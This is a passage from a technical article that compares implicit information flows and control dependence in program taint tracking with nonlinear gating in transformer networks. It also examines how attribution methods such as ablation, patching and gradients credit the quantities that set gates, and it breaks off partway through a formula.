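# Control dependence and implicit information flows in programs, compared with nonlinear gating in neural networks

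## How can a value influence another without being copied into it?

Information flow analysis studies which inputs of a computer program can affect which of its outputs. Most obviously, one value can affect another through calculation, as when a program adds two numbers and stores the sum. But a program can also test a value and run different instructions depending on the answer, so that the value affects the result even though no instruction copies any part of it there. Compiler writers and security researchers have studied this less visible influence since the 1970s, partly because the analysis tools with the lowest overhead, which follow data from one storage location to the next, miss it.

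Researchers who study trained neural networks seem to face the same difficulty. Their attribution methods score how much each input or internal component contributed to an output. Modern networks contain many gates, which are input-dependent factors that set how much of another quantity, the value, passes through. A gate at zero blocks the value and a gate at one lets it through whole, much as a test in a program decides whether an instruction runs. If the resemblance holds, an attribution method that follows only the values may miss whatever set the gates.

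### Control dependence

To reorder instructions or run them in parallel without changing the result, compiler writers need to know which instructions depend on which. *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization* (Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren, 1987) combines two kinds of dependence in a single graph. A data dependence holds between two statements when swapping them could leave a variable with the wrong value. For example, `D = A*E + 1` has to wait for `A = B*C`. A control dependence holds between a statement and a branch condition when the condition decides whether the statement runs. In `if (A) then B = C*D`, the assignment to `B` is control dependent on the condition `A`.

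The exact definition needs a control-flow graph. Its nodes are the statements and conditions of the program, and its arrows lead from each node to whatever may run next. There is one entry node, START, and one exit node, STOP. No node has more than two arrows leading out of it, and where there are two, one bears the label "true" and the other "false". A node W *post-dominates* a node V if every path from V to STOP, not counting V itself, contains W. Once execution has reached V, in other words, it cannot finish without passing through W. A node Y is then *control dependent* on a node X when two conditions hold:

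1. There is a path from X to Y on which Y post-dominates every node strictly between them.
2. Y does not post-dominate X.

The first condition means that the program must reach Y if it takes a particular branch out of X, and the second means that it may avoid Y if it takes another.

A three-line program can illustrate this. Its first two lines are the standard example in *Information Flow Control in WebKit's JavaScript Bytecode* (Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues, 2014), and the third only makes the result visible. The variable `h` (for "high") holds a secret that is either 0 or 1, and `l` (for "low") is public.

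```
l = 0
if (h) l = 1
output l
```

The assignment `l = 1` is control dependent on the test of `h`. An arrow leads directly from the test to the assignment, so no nodes lie between them and the first condition holds trivially. The program can also go straight from the test to the output, so the assignment does not post-dominate the test and the second condition holds too. The output statement runs whatever the value of `h`, because every path from the test goes through it. It therefore post-dominates the test and is not control dependent on it.

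Yet `h` determines what the program prints. The test affects the assignment through control dependence, and the assignment affects the output through data dependence. An analyst who leaves out the control step finds no connection between the secret and the printed number.

The same definition covers loops. A node never post-dominates itself, so the test at the head of a loop can be control dependent on itself. This is correct because the outcome of the test decides whether the test runs again.

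### Explicit and implicit flows

Dependence in this sense relates statements, but for security it is more useful to relate values by asking what someone who sees `y` has learned about `x`. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) presents a compiler check that rejects programs in which confidential data could reach a nonconfidential place. To build it, Denning and Denning had to specify how information gets from one variable to another.

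Their definition of an *explicit flow* from `x` to `y` is that the operations generating it do not depend on the value of `x`. The assignment `y := x` is the plainest case. It runs in the same way whatever `x` contains, and the contents move. An *implicit flow* from `x` to `y` occurs when a statement passes something to `y` from some arbitrary source, and whether that statement executes depends on `x`. The source can be a mere constant. In their example `x` is either 0 or 1 and the program is

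```
y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0
```

When the program finishes, `y` equals `x`, whether or not the assignment inside the conditional ran. The constant 0 contains no information about `x`, but whether the program assigned it to `y` reveals the value of `x`.

Chaudhuri (2010) writes in *Liberalizing Dependency* that data dependencies cause explicit flows and control dependencies cause implicit ones. Chaudhuri also compares how much information each can carry, using two small functions. One returns its protected argument and reveals everything about it. The other checks which of two cases the argument falls under and returns only the case, which reveals a single bit. The traditional objection to treating implicit flows as less dangerous, which Chaudhuri also notes, is that an attacker may be able to amplify the one-bit leak until it reveals the whole secret. In the program with `h` and `l`,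 no amplification is necessary because the secret is only one bit long.

Hough and Bell (2021), in *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships*, distinguish explicit from implicit flows in a way that is also useful for neural networks. In an explicit flow, the program computes the target's value from the source's value, whereas in an implicit flow the source *selects* the target's value. They count array lookups as implicit flows, along with branches, because a program that fetches the seventh element of a list uses the number seven to select the element rather than to compute it. Most authors use "implicit flow" only for branches and loops, and Hough and Bell acknowledge that their usage is broader. They also point out that selection does not guarantee influence. If every element of the list is the same, the index does not affect the result, so reporting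 a link between them would be a mistake.

### One program, two runs

*Taint tracking* is the most widely used way of following information through a running program. The analyst marks certain inputs, and the tracker passes the marks along as the program executes. It usually follows only explicit flows. *We are Family*, by Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld, sets out the rules for such a tracker. Constants carry no mark. A variable assigned the result of an expression loses its previous marks and takes on those of every variable in the expression. Tests and loops have no effect on marks.

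Here is what happens when such a tracker follows the three-line program, once for each value of the secret.

| Step | Run with h = 1 | Run with h = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| start | `h` is 1, marked | `h` is 0, marked |
| `l = 0` | `l` is 0, no mark | `l` is 0, no mark |
| `if (h)` | true; no marks change | false; no marks change |
| `l = 1` | `l` is 1, no mark | does not run |
| `output l` | prints 1, no mark | prints 0, no mark |

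In both columns, the printed number equals the secret but has no mark. An observer who knows the program's text and initially considers 0 and 1 equally possible can rule one out after seeing the output. The tracker has applied its rules correctly at every line. It leaves `l` unmarked because both assignments to `l` have a constant on the right-hand side, and constants carry no mark.

The two runs do differ in how the secret gets out. Balliu and colleagues show this by asking what an observer could learn from only part of the program. If we keep the statements that a run executed, in order, but delete the tests, we get `l = 0; l = 1; output l` when `h` is 1 and `l = 0; output l` when `h` is 0. Neither remnant contains `h`, so neither can reveal it, and both runs meet the security standard appropriate to taint tracking. If we then restore the tests but replace the branch that did not run with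 an instruction that does nothing, the results differ. When `h` is 1, we get the original program, which leaks `h`. When `h` is 0, we get a program that leaks nothing, because it sets `l` to 0, tests `h`, does nothing either way and prints 0.

The leak in the first run is visible in the code that ran, but the leak in the second is not. Balliu and colleagues call the first an *observable implicit flow* and the second a *hidden implicit flow*, terms they took from Cristian-Alexandru Staicu and Michael Pradel. A hidden implicit flow is information conveyed by a branch that the program did not take. The tracker would still miss it even if it also marked anything the program writes while inside a branch on a marked value. Bichhawat and colleagues show with this same program that `l` would then be marked when `h` is 1 but unmarked when `h` is 0, because the program skips the write in that run.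 The presence or absence of the mark would then reveal the secret too.

*An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (Staicu, Schoepe et al., 2019) gives a more realistic example. A program sets a variable `gotIt` to false, changes it to true if the user's password is "topSecret", and sends `gotIt` over the network. If the password is "topSecret", the recipient learns it through an observable flow. If the password is "abc", the recipient gets the word "false" and learns through a hidden flow that the password is not "topSecret". This reveals very little, since nearly all possible passwords remain possible. A hidden flow can reveal all of a secret or almost none of it, depending on how many possible values are ruled out when the branch is not taken.

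Many practical tools ignore implicit flows because tracking them adds running time and causes over-tainting, where so many values are marked that the marks are no longer informative.

One more version of the program is needed before turning to networks. A programmer could drop the test and write

```
l = h*1 + (1 - h)*0
```

This gives `l` the same final value as before for both values of `h`. It has no branch, so all of it runs every time, and because `h` appears on the right-hand side, the simplest tracker marks `l` in both runs. The flow from `h` to `l` is now explicit instead of implicit, though the function from `h` to `l` is unchanged. Whether a flow is implicit therefore depends on how the computation is written. Neural networks are written in the second style, with multiplication where a programmer might have used a branch.

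### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares understanding a transformer to reverse-engineering a compiled program, and much of the vocabulary below comes from that paper.

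At each token position there is a running vector, the *residual stream*. It begins as the vector for the token, and every component of every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) condenses a layer to one line:

$$r_{\ell+1}(t) = r_\ell(t) + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_\ell)_t + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(r_\ell(t))$$

Here $r_\ell(t)$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the two added terms are the outputs of the attention heads and of the MLP. The formula is schematic. In the standard arrangement, the MLP takes its input after attention has added its output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes out this arrangement in full.

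The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, applies a nonlinear function $g$ such as ReLU or GELU to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = g(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}} = \sum_u n_u\, w_u$$

The sum on the right is the same calculation, written neuron by neuron. Each neuron $u$ has an output vector $w_u$, fixed after training, and an activation $n_u$ that depends on the input and sets how much of $w_u$ is added to the stream.

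An *attention head* moves information between positions. For the current position $i$ it computes a score against every position $j$ up to and including $i$, by taking the dot product of a "query" vector from $i$ with a "key" vector from $j$ and dividing by a constant. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which yields positive weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head's output is a weighted sum of what it picks up at each position:

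$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The *QK circuit* (query and key) produces the attention weights, and the *OV circuit* (output and value) determines what the head copies from a position it attends to. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. For a model with attention and no MLPs, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) expresses each circuit as a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry in the QK table is the score between two tokens, and each entry in the OV table is how much attending to one token raises or lowers the model's output for another.

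Before each of these blocks there is usually a *layer normalization*, which subtracts the mean of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Because the standard deviation depends on the input, this division is not linear. Ferrando and colleagues repeat the observation that one can treat it as linear, apart from an added constant, if the standard deviation is held fixed. This is an example of *freezing*, in which the analyst treats an input-dependent factor as a constant during attribution, so nothing gets credit for setting it.

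After the last layer, the model multiplies the final stream by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score, a *logit*, for each possible next token. Because the stream is a sum and this last step is linear (once the final normalization, if there is one, is frozen), each token's logit splits exactly into contributions from each head, each MLP and the original token vector. This decomposition resembles the data-only tracker because it records what every component wrote into the stream, but not why a head attended to one word rather than another or why a neuron was on.

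### Measuring influence in a network

Researchers can find out how much a component matters by changing it and observing the output, or by using gradients to estimate what such a change would do.

In *ablation*, the simplest intervention, the experimenter removes something, or sets it to zero or an average, and measures how much the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues describe a version for input tokens that scores each token by the probability of the predicted word with the token present minus its probability with the token removed.

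*Patching* replaces one of a model's activations with one the model produced on another input. The experimenter chooses two inputs that differ in a particular respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) follows common usage in calling them the clean and the corrupted input. The experimenter runs the model on both, then runs it again on the corrupted input with one activation swapped for its counterpart from the clean run. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the experimenter compares this patched run with the ordinary run on the corrupted input, and that if the swap restores the clean answer, the component carried something the answer depended on. In a finer variant called path patching, the experimenter can send the changed output of earlier heads into only a later head's queries,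 only its keys, or only its values, according to the glossary of *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023). The experimenter can therefore change where a head attends without changing what it would copy from each position.

After an intervention, the model recomputes everything downstream, including the gates, so a component that acts only by opening a gate still shows an effect. This takes a lot of computation in large models, because each component requires a separate run and there are many components.

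Slopes are cheaper. *Gradient times input* multiplies each input $x_i$ by the rate at which the output $f$ changes as that input changes:

$$\text{score}(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

Gradient-based attribution relies on a first-order expansion, which treats the network as linear around the current input. Ferrando and colleagues list saturation among its known problems. A saturated gate is so far open or shut that small changes to its input barely move it, so the gradient there is close to zero no matter how much the gate affects the output.

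*Attribution patching* applies the same shortcut to patching. For an activation $a$ and some measure $m$ of the output, such as the difference between two logits, the score is the difference in the activation times the gradient:

$$\text{score}(a) = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

The formula needs only one run on each input and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, to cover all components. *What Drives Representation Steering?* justifies using approximations of this kind by the amount of computation that direct patching requires across a whole dataset.

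We can work out on paper how the four methods treat a gate. Let $y = s(h)\,v$, where $s(h)$ is 1 if $h$ is positive and 0 otherwise. This is the arithmetic form of the program `y = 0; if (h > 0) y = v`. In the clean run, $h = 2$ and $v = 3$, so $y = 3$. In the corrupted run, $h = -1$ and $v$ is still 3, so $y = 0$.

| Method | Credit to h | Credit to v |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation (set to zero in the clean run) | 3 | 3 |
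| Patching (clean activation into the corrupted run) | 3 | 0 |
| Gradient times input (clean run) | 0 | 3 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0 |

Patching correctly attributes the change in $y$ to $h$, the only value that differs between the two runs. Ablation assigns 3 each to $h$ and $v$, which adds up to twice the output, because removing either one reduces the output to 0. Gradient times input assigns the whole output to $v$. Attribution patching shows no effect for any value, although $y$ went from 0 to 3.

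A hard switch is the worst case, however. $h$ gets zero credit because $s$ is flat on both sides of its jump; multiplication alone does not hide anything from a gradient. If $s$ rose gradually and $h$ lay on the slope, both gradient methods would give $h$ some credit, perhaps too much or too little. Freezing $s(h)$ would remove even that credit. The gates in real transformers are graded over at least part of their range, so the toy example shows that the value controlling a gate can get no credit, but not how often this happens.

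In a standard dense transformer, no test on the data decides whether a neuron or a head is computed; the model computes all of them on every input. A taint tracker following the code would find explicit flows throughout and mark nearly every number after the first few layers, an extreme case of over-tainting, so it would not settle whether networks have a counterpart to implicit flows. If they do, it lies where the network multiplies two quantities, and in how an analyst treats the factor that came from elsewhere. The comparison depends on which operations multiply a value by a gate that sets how much of it passes, and on how closely the gate behaves like a switch. It also depends on whether an attribution method, when a quantity affects the output only by setting a gate, gives that quantity a score that reflects its effect or credits the value the gate let through.

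## How have program analysts tracked implicit flows, and at what cost?

A tracker can catch a condition's influence by marking everything the program writes while that condition decides what runs. Denning and Denning worked out in 1977 which statements a condition controls. But programs test conditions constantly, so the marks soon spread to values that have little to do with the marked input. Much of the later work is about finding which conditions a tracker can ignore.

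### Marking whatever a condition controls

The standard way to track implicit flows is with a *program-counter label*. The program counter records which instruction is running, and its label marks whether knowing this would reveal something secret. *Implicit Flows*, by King, Hicks and colleagues, describes how a compiler uses the label before the program runs. When the compiler reaches a test on a secret value, it sets the label to "secret" for the code in both branches and rejects any assignment to a public variable there. For example, it rejects `if (h) l = 1` when `h` is secret and `l` is public. Because the compiler checks both branches, it catches hidden implicit flows as well as observable ones.

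A tracker that follows a running program can do similar bookkeeping. Clause, Li and Orso, in *Dytan*, give three rules:

1. When the program reaches a test, the tracker puts the marks of the tested values on a list.
2. Whatever the program writes while those marks are on the list receives them.
3. When the program reaches the point where the branches rejoin, the tracker takes the marks off the list.

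The branches rejoin at the test's *immediate post-dominator*, the first statement that the program must pass through whichever branch it takes.

Unlike the compiler, this tracker sees only the branch that runs. In the three-line program with `h` and `l`, it marks `l` in one run and not in the other. With a second test, a program can leak the whole secret without printing a marked value in either run. Let `x` be a secret that is 0 or 1:

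```
y = 1; z = 1
if (x) y = 0
if (y) z = 0
output z
```

| Step | Run with x = 1 | Run with x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| `y = 1; z = 1` | both are 1, no marks | both are 1, no marks |
| `if (x) y = 0` | `y` is 0, marked | skipped; `y` is 1, no mark |
| `if (y) z = 0` | skipped; `z` is 1, no mark | `z` is 0, no mark |
| `output z` | prints 1, no mark | prints 0, no mark |

The *no-sensitive-upgrade* check closes this gap. As Staicu and colleagues explain, the tracker stops the program as soon as the program tries to write to an unmarked variable under a marked condition. Here that happens at `y = 0` in the run where `x` is 1. The other run finishes and prints 0. An observer who notices that a run has stopped can still work out `x`, but the usual security standard, *noninterference*, allows this. As Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues define it in *Explicit Secrecy*, noninterference requires two runs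 to produce the same output, whatever their secrets, if they start with the same public values and both finish.

The check also stops harmless programs. In an example from Staicu and colleagues, a program sets a variable to "Home" if the user's location falls in a certain range, then builds a sentence from it. The program never sends the sentence anywhere, but the check halts it at the first assignment. A more lenient version, *permissive upgrade*, allows the assignment and halts the program only if it later uses the variable outside the branch. It still halts this program one step later, when the program builds the sentence. To prevent this, the programmer has to add an *upgrade statement*, which marks the variable whether or not the location is in the range.

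Another remedy changes the program so that an ordinary data tracker will catch the flow. The analyst adds a *pseudo-use* of the condition to each assignment, meaning a term that mentions the condition without altering the result:

```
if (h) l = 1 + 0*h
else   l = l + 0*h
```

The simplest tracker now marks `l` in both runs, as it does in the branch-free version of this program, because control dependence has become data dependence. The `else` line doesn't change the value of `l` and exists only to carry the mark. The test stays in place, whereas a compiler doing if-conversion replaces it.

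Clause and colleagues, like Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2010) in *Strict Control Dependence and Its Effect on Dynamic Information Flow Analyses*, insert an assignment of the form `x = x` into the branch that does not assign `x`. The variable then gets its marks from the list of active conditions. The tool must first work out which variables the other branch would have written. Bao and colleagues point out that this is hard in general, because a branch can contain further branches and call many functions.

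### Why the marks spread

A program-counter label depends on where an assignment appears, not on what it does. In an example from King and colleagues, the compiler rejects `if h == 0 then l := 1 else l := 1`, even though this code always sets `l` to 1 and so reveals nothing about `h`.

A data-only tracker, which ignores conditions, can still raise false alarms. For example, `if (h == 0) output h else output 0` prints 0 whatever `h` is. The tracker reports a leak when `h` is 0 because the program then prints a marked variable, even though the test makes that output harmless. Schoepe and colleagues show that security against explicit flows and noninterference are independent, so a program can satisfy either one and fail the other.

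Over-tainting is much worse when branches take a long time to rejoin. Hough and Bell illustrate this with a short Java method that decodes text from web addresses. It turns each plus sign into a space, copies every other character, and throws an exception if the input contains a space. They run it on "Hello+World" with a separate mark on each character, and the tracker follows only one condition, the test for a plus sign, which is needed to connect the plus sign with the space in the output.

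Because the exception lets the program leave the method without reaching its last line, the branches rejoin only at the method's exit, and the condition stays on the list until then. Every letter of "World" therefore gets the plus sign's mark as well as its own. A letter in place of the plus sign would have left "World" unchanged, but a space would have caused the exception and prevented any output. The marks therefore record a real dependence, but it doesn't help explain why the sixth letter of the output is a "W" or the seventh an "o".

 

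Loops make the marks accumulate. A second method in the same paper decodes "%48%69%21" into "Hi!", turning every three input characters into one. After each percent sign, the program moves its position counter forward by two extra places, so the counter gets the percent sign's mark and passes it to every character the program looks up later. The "!" should have three marks but ends up with five.

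Hough and Bell also cite two debugging tools that ran into this problem. One, meant to find the cause of configuration errors, flagged almost every setting as the cause. The other, meant to find the inputs that made a program fail, marked almost all of one program's approximately 15 million inputs.

### Tracking only some conditions

Dytan, the 2007 tool for which Clause and his coauthors wrote their three rules, lets users turn control-flow tainting on or off in a configuration file, for all conditions at once. Clause and colleagues marked the data that the Firefox browser received from the network and the file that the compression program gzip read, then counted the marked bytes in memory at the end of each run. Turning control-flow tainting off reduced the count by between 20% and almost 45%. With it on, gzip ran about 50 times slower than normal, compared with about 30 times slower for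 data flow alone. They did not check whether the additional marks from control flow were correct, and many may have been wrong.

Bao and colleagues choose among conditions by how much each one reveals. If a program sets `output` to 1 only when `secret == 1000`, anyone who sees the 1 knows the secret exactly, whereas the test `secret > 1000` would leave many values possible. They call the first case *strict control dependence*. A statement is strictly control dependent on a comparison if its execution implies that the two sides were equal or differed by a constant known in advance.

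Most strict conditions are equality tests, and only the "equal" outcome counts. In the earlier program that checks for the password "topSecret", a strict tracker would mark the answer "true" and leave "false" unmarked, which fits how much each answer reveals. Other comparisons can also be strict. For example, a loop that counts up from 0 while `i < end` stops exactly when `i` equals `end`, provided it runs at least once. Between 9% and 20% of branches were strict in the 11 benchmark programs that Bao and colleagues examined.

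One of these programs plays chess and reads the board from a string such as "3rn2k/2pb1rpp/". Letters stand for pieces, digits for runs of empty squares, and slashes for the ends of rows. The trackers give different results for which characters put a pawn on square c7. A data-only tracker returns none, because the program identifies each character by comparing it with table entries. A tracker that follows every condition returns the whole string. The strict tracker returns "/2p". The slash begins a new row, the 2 skips two squares, and the p places the pawn.

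To measure accuracy, Bao and colleagues changed one input at a time and recorded which outputs changed. They counted an input as relevant to an output if every change they made to it altered the output or made it disappear. Three of the 11 programs ran out of memory. The averages for the other eight were:

| What the tracker follows | Share of reported inputs that were not relevant | Share of relevant inputs that it missed |
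|---|---|---|
| Data dependence only | 1.16% | 75.10% |
| Data and strict control dependence | 7.81% | 7.38% |
| Data and all control dependence | 44.75% | under 0.01% |

Following strict dependences slowed the programs by 76% on average, while following all control dependences slowed them by 294%. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their error rates depend on this definition of relevance, which closely resembles the definition of strictness and so gives the strict tracker an advantage. Under an alternative they mention, an input is relevant if any change to it alters the output. Some of the inputs in the bottom row's 44.75% would then be correct, and the strict tracker would miss more relevant inputs.

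Conflux, the tracker that Hough and Bell built, also keeps only equality tests, but it limits what each test covers. A test covers a statement only if the program cannot reach that statement without taking a particular branch of the test. In the plus-sign decoder, the test for a plus sign therefore covers the line that writes the space and nothing after it.

The second limit deals with loops. Conflux ignores a condition's effect on an assignment if the tested value changes from pass to pass but the assignment does the same thing each time. Moving the counter forward by two is such an assignment, since a percent sign found on a later pass would have had the same effect. Writing a decoded character is different because each pass writes to a new place in the output. Conflux therefore marks the character but not the counter, which gives the exclamation mark its correct three marks.

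Hough and Bell tested Conflux on 48 tasks that encode or decode text, where the correct marks are known because each piece of output represents a particular piece of input. They scored each tracker from 0 to 1 with the F1 measure, which penalizes both missing and surplus marks. Conflux scored best or tied for best on 43 tasks, data-only tracking on 23, their own version of strict control dependence on 21, and full control tracking on 3. Conflux produced surplus marks on 2 tasks, the strict tracker on 28, and the full tracker on 45. When they lengthened the inputs from 8 to 1,024 units, Conflux's score stayed constant on all but 2 tasks, while the full tracker's fell to zero on 45.

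These tasks suit Conflux, which its developers designed for programs that preserve information. But even here it misses flows that depend on other kinds of test. For example, an encoder often checks whether a character lies within a range, and Conflux then fails to connect the character with the percent sign that the program writes for it. On one program that prepares text for web pages, Conflux missed all 36 correct marks, while the strict tracker found them all.

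### Do implicit flows matter in practice?

In 2008, King and colleagues tested the compiler-style check on code where they expected implicit flows to matter most. They chose three login methods from a Java library for SSH (a protocol for secure remote access) and three cryptographic functions from another library. They labelled passwords, keys and similar data as secret, ran the check, and then checked by hand whether the program could follow the path behind each alarm.

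The check raised 887 alarms. Of the 870 about implicit flows, 725 were false and 145 were real. All 17 alarms about explicit flows were real. Implicit flows accounted for about nine in ten of the real leaks and all of the false alarms. The login code had no explicit leaks, so a data-only tracker would have reported nothing there.

The false alarms came mainly from exceptions, as in the plus-sign decoder. In Java, almost any line might fail because an object is missing or an array index is out of range. If that happens after a test on a secret, the crash may reveal the test's result. Each possible failure therefore adds a branch that the programmer did not write, and the compiler has to assume that the branch can be taken unless it can prove otherwise. Unchecked exceptions of this kind produced 757 alarms, 706 of them false, largely because the failures could not happen. Ordinary tests produced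 46 alarms, 14 of them false.

"Real" here means only that the path was possible. Most of the real alarms were technical violations, such as an output buffer whose size depended on the size of the secret data. King and colleagues did not try to judge how serious these violations were.

Staicu and colleagues took 56 JavaScript programs with known security problems and asked which kinds of tracking would detect them. Explicit flows occurred in all but one program and hidden implicit flows in only five. Data-only tracking was enough to detect the problems in the 46 programs written for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. In many of these, an attacker's text could reach a command that executes it, or a pattern-matching routine that it could keep running for a long time.

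The other ten programs ran in a browser, and most of them collected details that could identify a user's device or reveal browsing history. The tracker had to follow observable implicit flows in these programs. For example, a script might measure the width of some text, use the result to test whether a certain font is installed, and send off the answer. None of the problems in the collection required the tracker to follow hidden flows.

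Tracking observable flows greatly increased the share of assignments that wrote marked data; with data-only tracking, the share was 45.4% lower. Adding hidden flows hardly changed this share, but it required stopping programs, usually without good reason. The no-sensitive-upgrade check raised 5.46 times as many alarms as permissive upgrade, and most of the alarms from permissive upgrade were false.

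The result for hidden flows is weaker than it looks because Staicu and colleagues could count a hidden flow only where their tests had shown what the other branch would write. In five of the ten browser programs, the tests never took both branches of any condition that depended on marked data. Those are also the programs in which implicit flows mattered. Staicu and colleagues also note that most of the 56 programs were not malicious, and an attacker who knows that a tracker ignores hidden flows has a reason to use them.

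### Learning a program's flows with a neural network

The trackers described so far apply a rule to each instruction. *Neutaint* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a small neural network to predict, from the bytes of a program's input, whether each branch condition will be true or false. The training data come from running the program on about 2,000 varied inputs and recording the outcome of each condition. To find which bytes matter, *Neutaint* computes the gradient of the network's outputs with respect to each byte and adds up the absolute values.

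In effect, this is gradient attribution applied to an imitation of the program. The program's own gradient would be useless because a condition such as `x > 10` changes abruptly from false to true. The network's output instead passes through a sigmoid $\sigma$, an S-shaped function that rises gradually from 0 to 1. If the network has learned $\sigma(x - 10.5)$, its slope at $x = 12$ is about 0.15, so the method credits `x` with influencing the branch even though a small change to `x` would not alter the outcome.

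The credit depends on the network imitating the program imperfectly. The much steeper $\sigma(10(x - 10.5))$ would match the program more closely, but its slope at 12 would be about 0.000003 because the sigmoid is saturated there. The training inputs also have to produce both outcomes of the condition. If a condition is true in every training run, the network can fit it with a constant, whose gradient is zero.

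Dongdong She and colleagues give an example from TinyXML, a program that reads structured text files. When TinyXML finds a slash in a certain place, it sets a variable to a constant, and a later test uses that variable. Trackers that follow only data flow miss the connection between the slash and the test, because the constant isn't computed from the input. Neutaint can recover the connection because its neural network learns directly how the input bytes relate to the later test.

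She and colleagues used Neutaint and three conventional trackers to look for the input bytes with the most influence on branches in six larger programs. They estimated the correct locations of these bytes from where each file format keeps its headers and other structural information. On average, 68% of the bytes that Neutaint picked were in those locations. The best conventional tracker could not finish one program and averaged 58% on the other five. Neutaint averaged 76% on those five and scored 29% on the sixth.

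None of the three conventional trackers followed control flow, so the comparison does not show how Neutaint would fare against Dytan or Conflux. In a separate test on a small image-file reader, where the selected conditions involved no implicit flows, one of the conventional trackers found 17,184 of 17,188 flows and Neutaint found 17,160.

### Which conditions deserve tracking?

For some purposes, a tracker can safely ignore conditions and follow only data flow. To take over a program by overwriting its memory, an attacker usually has to supply the data that ends up there. Clause and colleagues set Dytan to follow data flow alone, and it stopped all 18 such attacks in a standard test suite. The same applies to code injection. Staicu and colleagues count an alarm as false in a case where an attacker's text could decide whether a command ran but not what the command contained. By contrast,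 when a script spies on its user, the outcome of a condition may be the information it steals.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a condition unimportant. Bao and colleagues judge a condition by how tightly it ties the result to the tested value. Hough and Bell object that a small amount of information is not in itself a reason to drop a mark. The assignment `y = x % 2` reveals only whether `x` is odd or even, yet everyone expects a tracker to mark `y`. They argue that over-tainting arises because control dependence includes paths the program did not take, while users usually want to know what happened in a particular run.

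In the chess program, strict tracking finds the three characters that fix the piece on c7, meaning that changing any of them would change the piece. The list is longer if we include every character that could affect that square. For example, replacing an earlier piece with a slash would end a row too soon and shift everything after it.

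## Is a ReLU, GELU or gated MLP unit a branch?

An analyst can find a program's conditions by reading its code, but an MLP layer contains no explicit tests. It has only matrix multiplications and a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately, so any condition must be in that function. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* that without the nonlinear function, a feedforward network of any depth would reduce to an affine map, meaning multiplication by a single matrix plus a constant.

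### Splitting a neuron into a gate and a value

The simplest common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, where $z$ is the weighted sum that enters the neuron. Huybrechs (2025), in *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks*, writes it as a conditional:

```
if z >= 0 then z else 0
```

We can also write ReLU as a value, $z$, multiplied by a gate, a step that equals 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. GELU and SiLU (also called Swish) have the same form with smoother gates. In the table, $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid.

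| Unit | Value times gate | Gate at z = −1 | Gate at z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $z \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0]$ | 0 | 1 |
| GELU | $z \cdot \Phi(z)$ | 0.159 | 0.841 |
| SiLU | $z \cdot \sigma(z)$ | 0.269 | 0.731 |

*Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating* (Sabih, Hannig and Teich, 2026) puts the SiLU, GELU and ReLU gates into one family, $\sigma(\tau z)$, where $\tau$ sets how sharply the gate opens. Setting $\tau = 1$ gives SiLU exactly, and $\tau = 1.702$ gives GELU with an error below 0.3%. As $\tau$ grows, the gate approaches ReLU's step.

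Many language models now use gated units, which compute the gate and the value from separate weights. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) traces them to work by Dauphin and colleagues in 2017 and Shazeer in 2020, and lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use the variant called SwiGLU. A SwiGLU neuron has three weight vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe how it turns the normalized residual stream $x$ into an addition to the stream:

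$$\mathrm{Swish}(g)\cdot u \cdot w_{\text{out}}, \qquad g = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$$

Here $\mathrm{Swish}(g)$ is the gate and $u$ is the value. Because $\mathrm{Swish}(g)$ is close to $g$ when $g$ is large, the gate has no upper limit and can amplify the value as well as let it through.

### Activation patterns and execution paths

A network of two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of a number:

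$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

When $x$ is 2, only the neuron that reads $x$ is on, and the network computes $f(x) = x$. When $x$ is −2, only the neuron that reads $-x$ is on, and the network computes $f(x) = -x$. If we fix the gates at their values for $x = 2$ and then input −2, the network outputs −2 instead of 2. The frozen network is correct for inputs that would have set the gates the same way, and can be wrong for others. The same is true of a program reduced to the statements that ran on one input, with its tests deleted.

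Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka (2021), in *What training reveals about neural network complexity*, write out the general case. For a network with $d$ layers, weight matrices $W_l$ and constants $b_l$,

$$f(x) = W_d\bigl(\cdots S_2(x)\,(W_2\,S_1(x)\,(W_1x + b_1) + b_2)\cdots\bigr) + b_d$$

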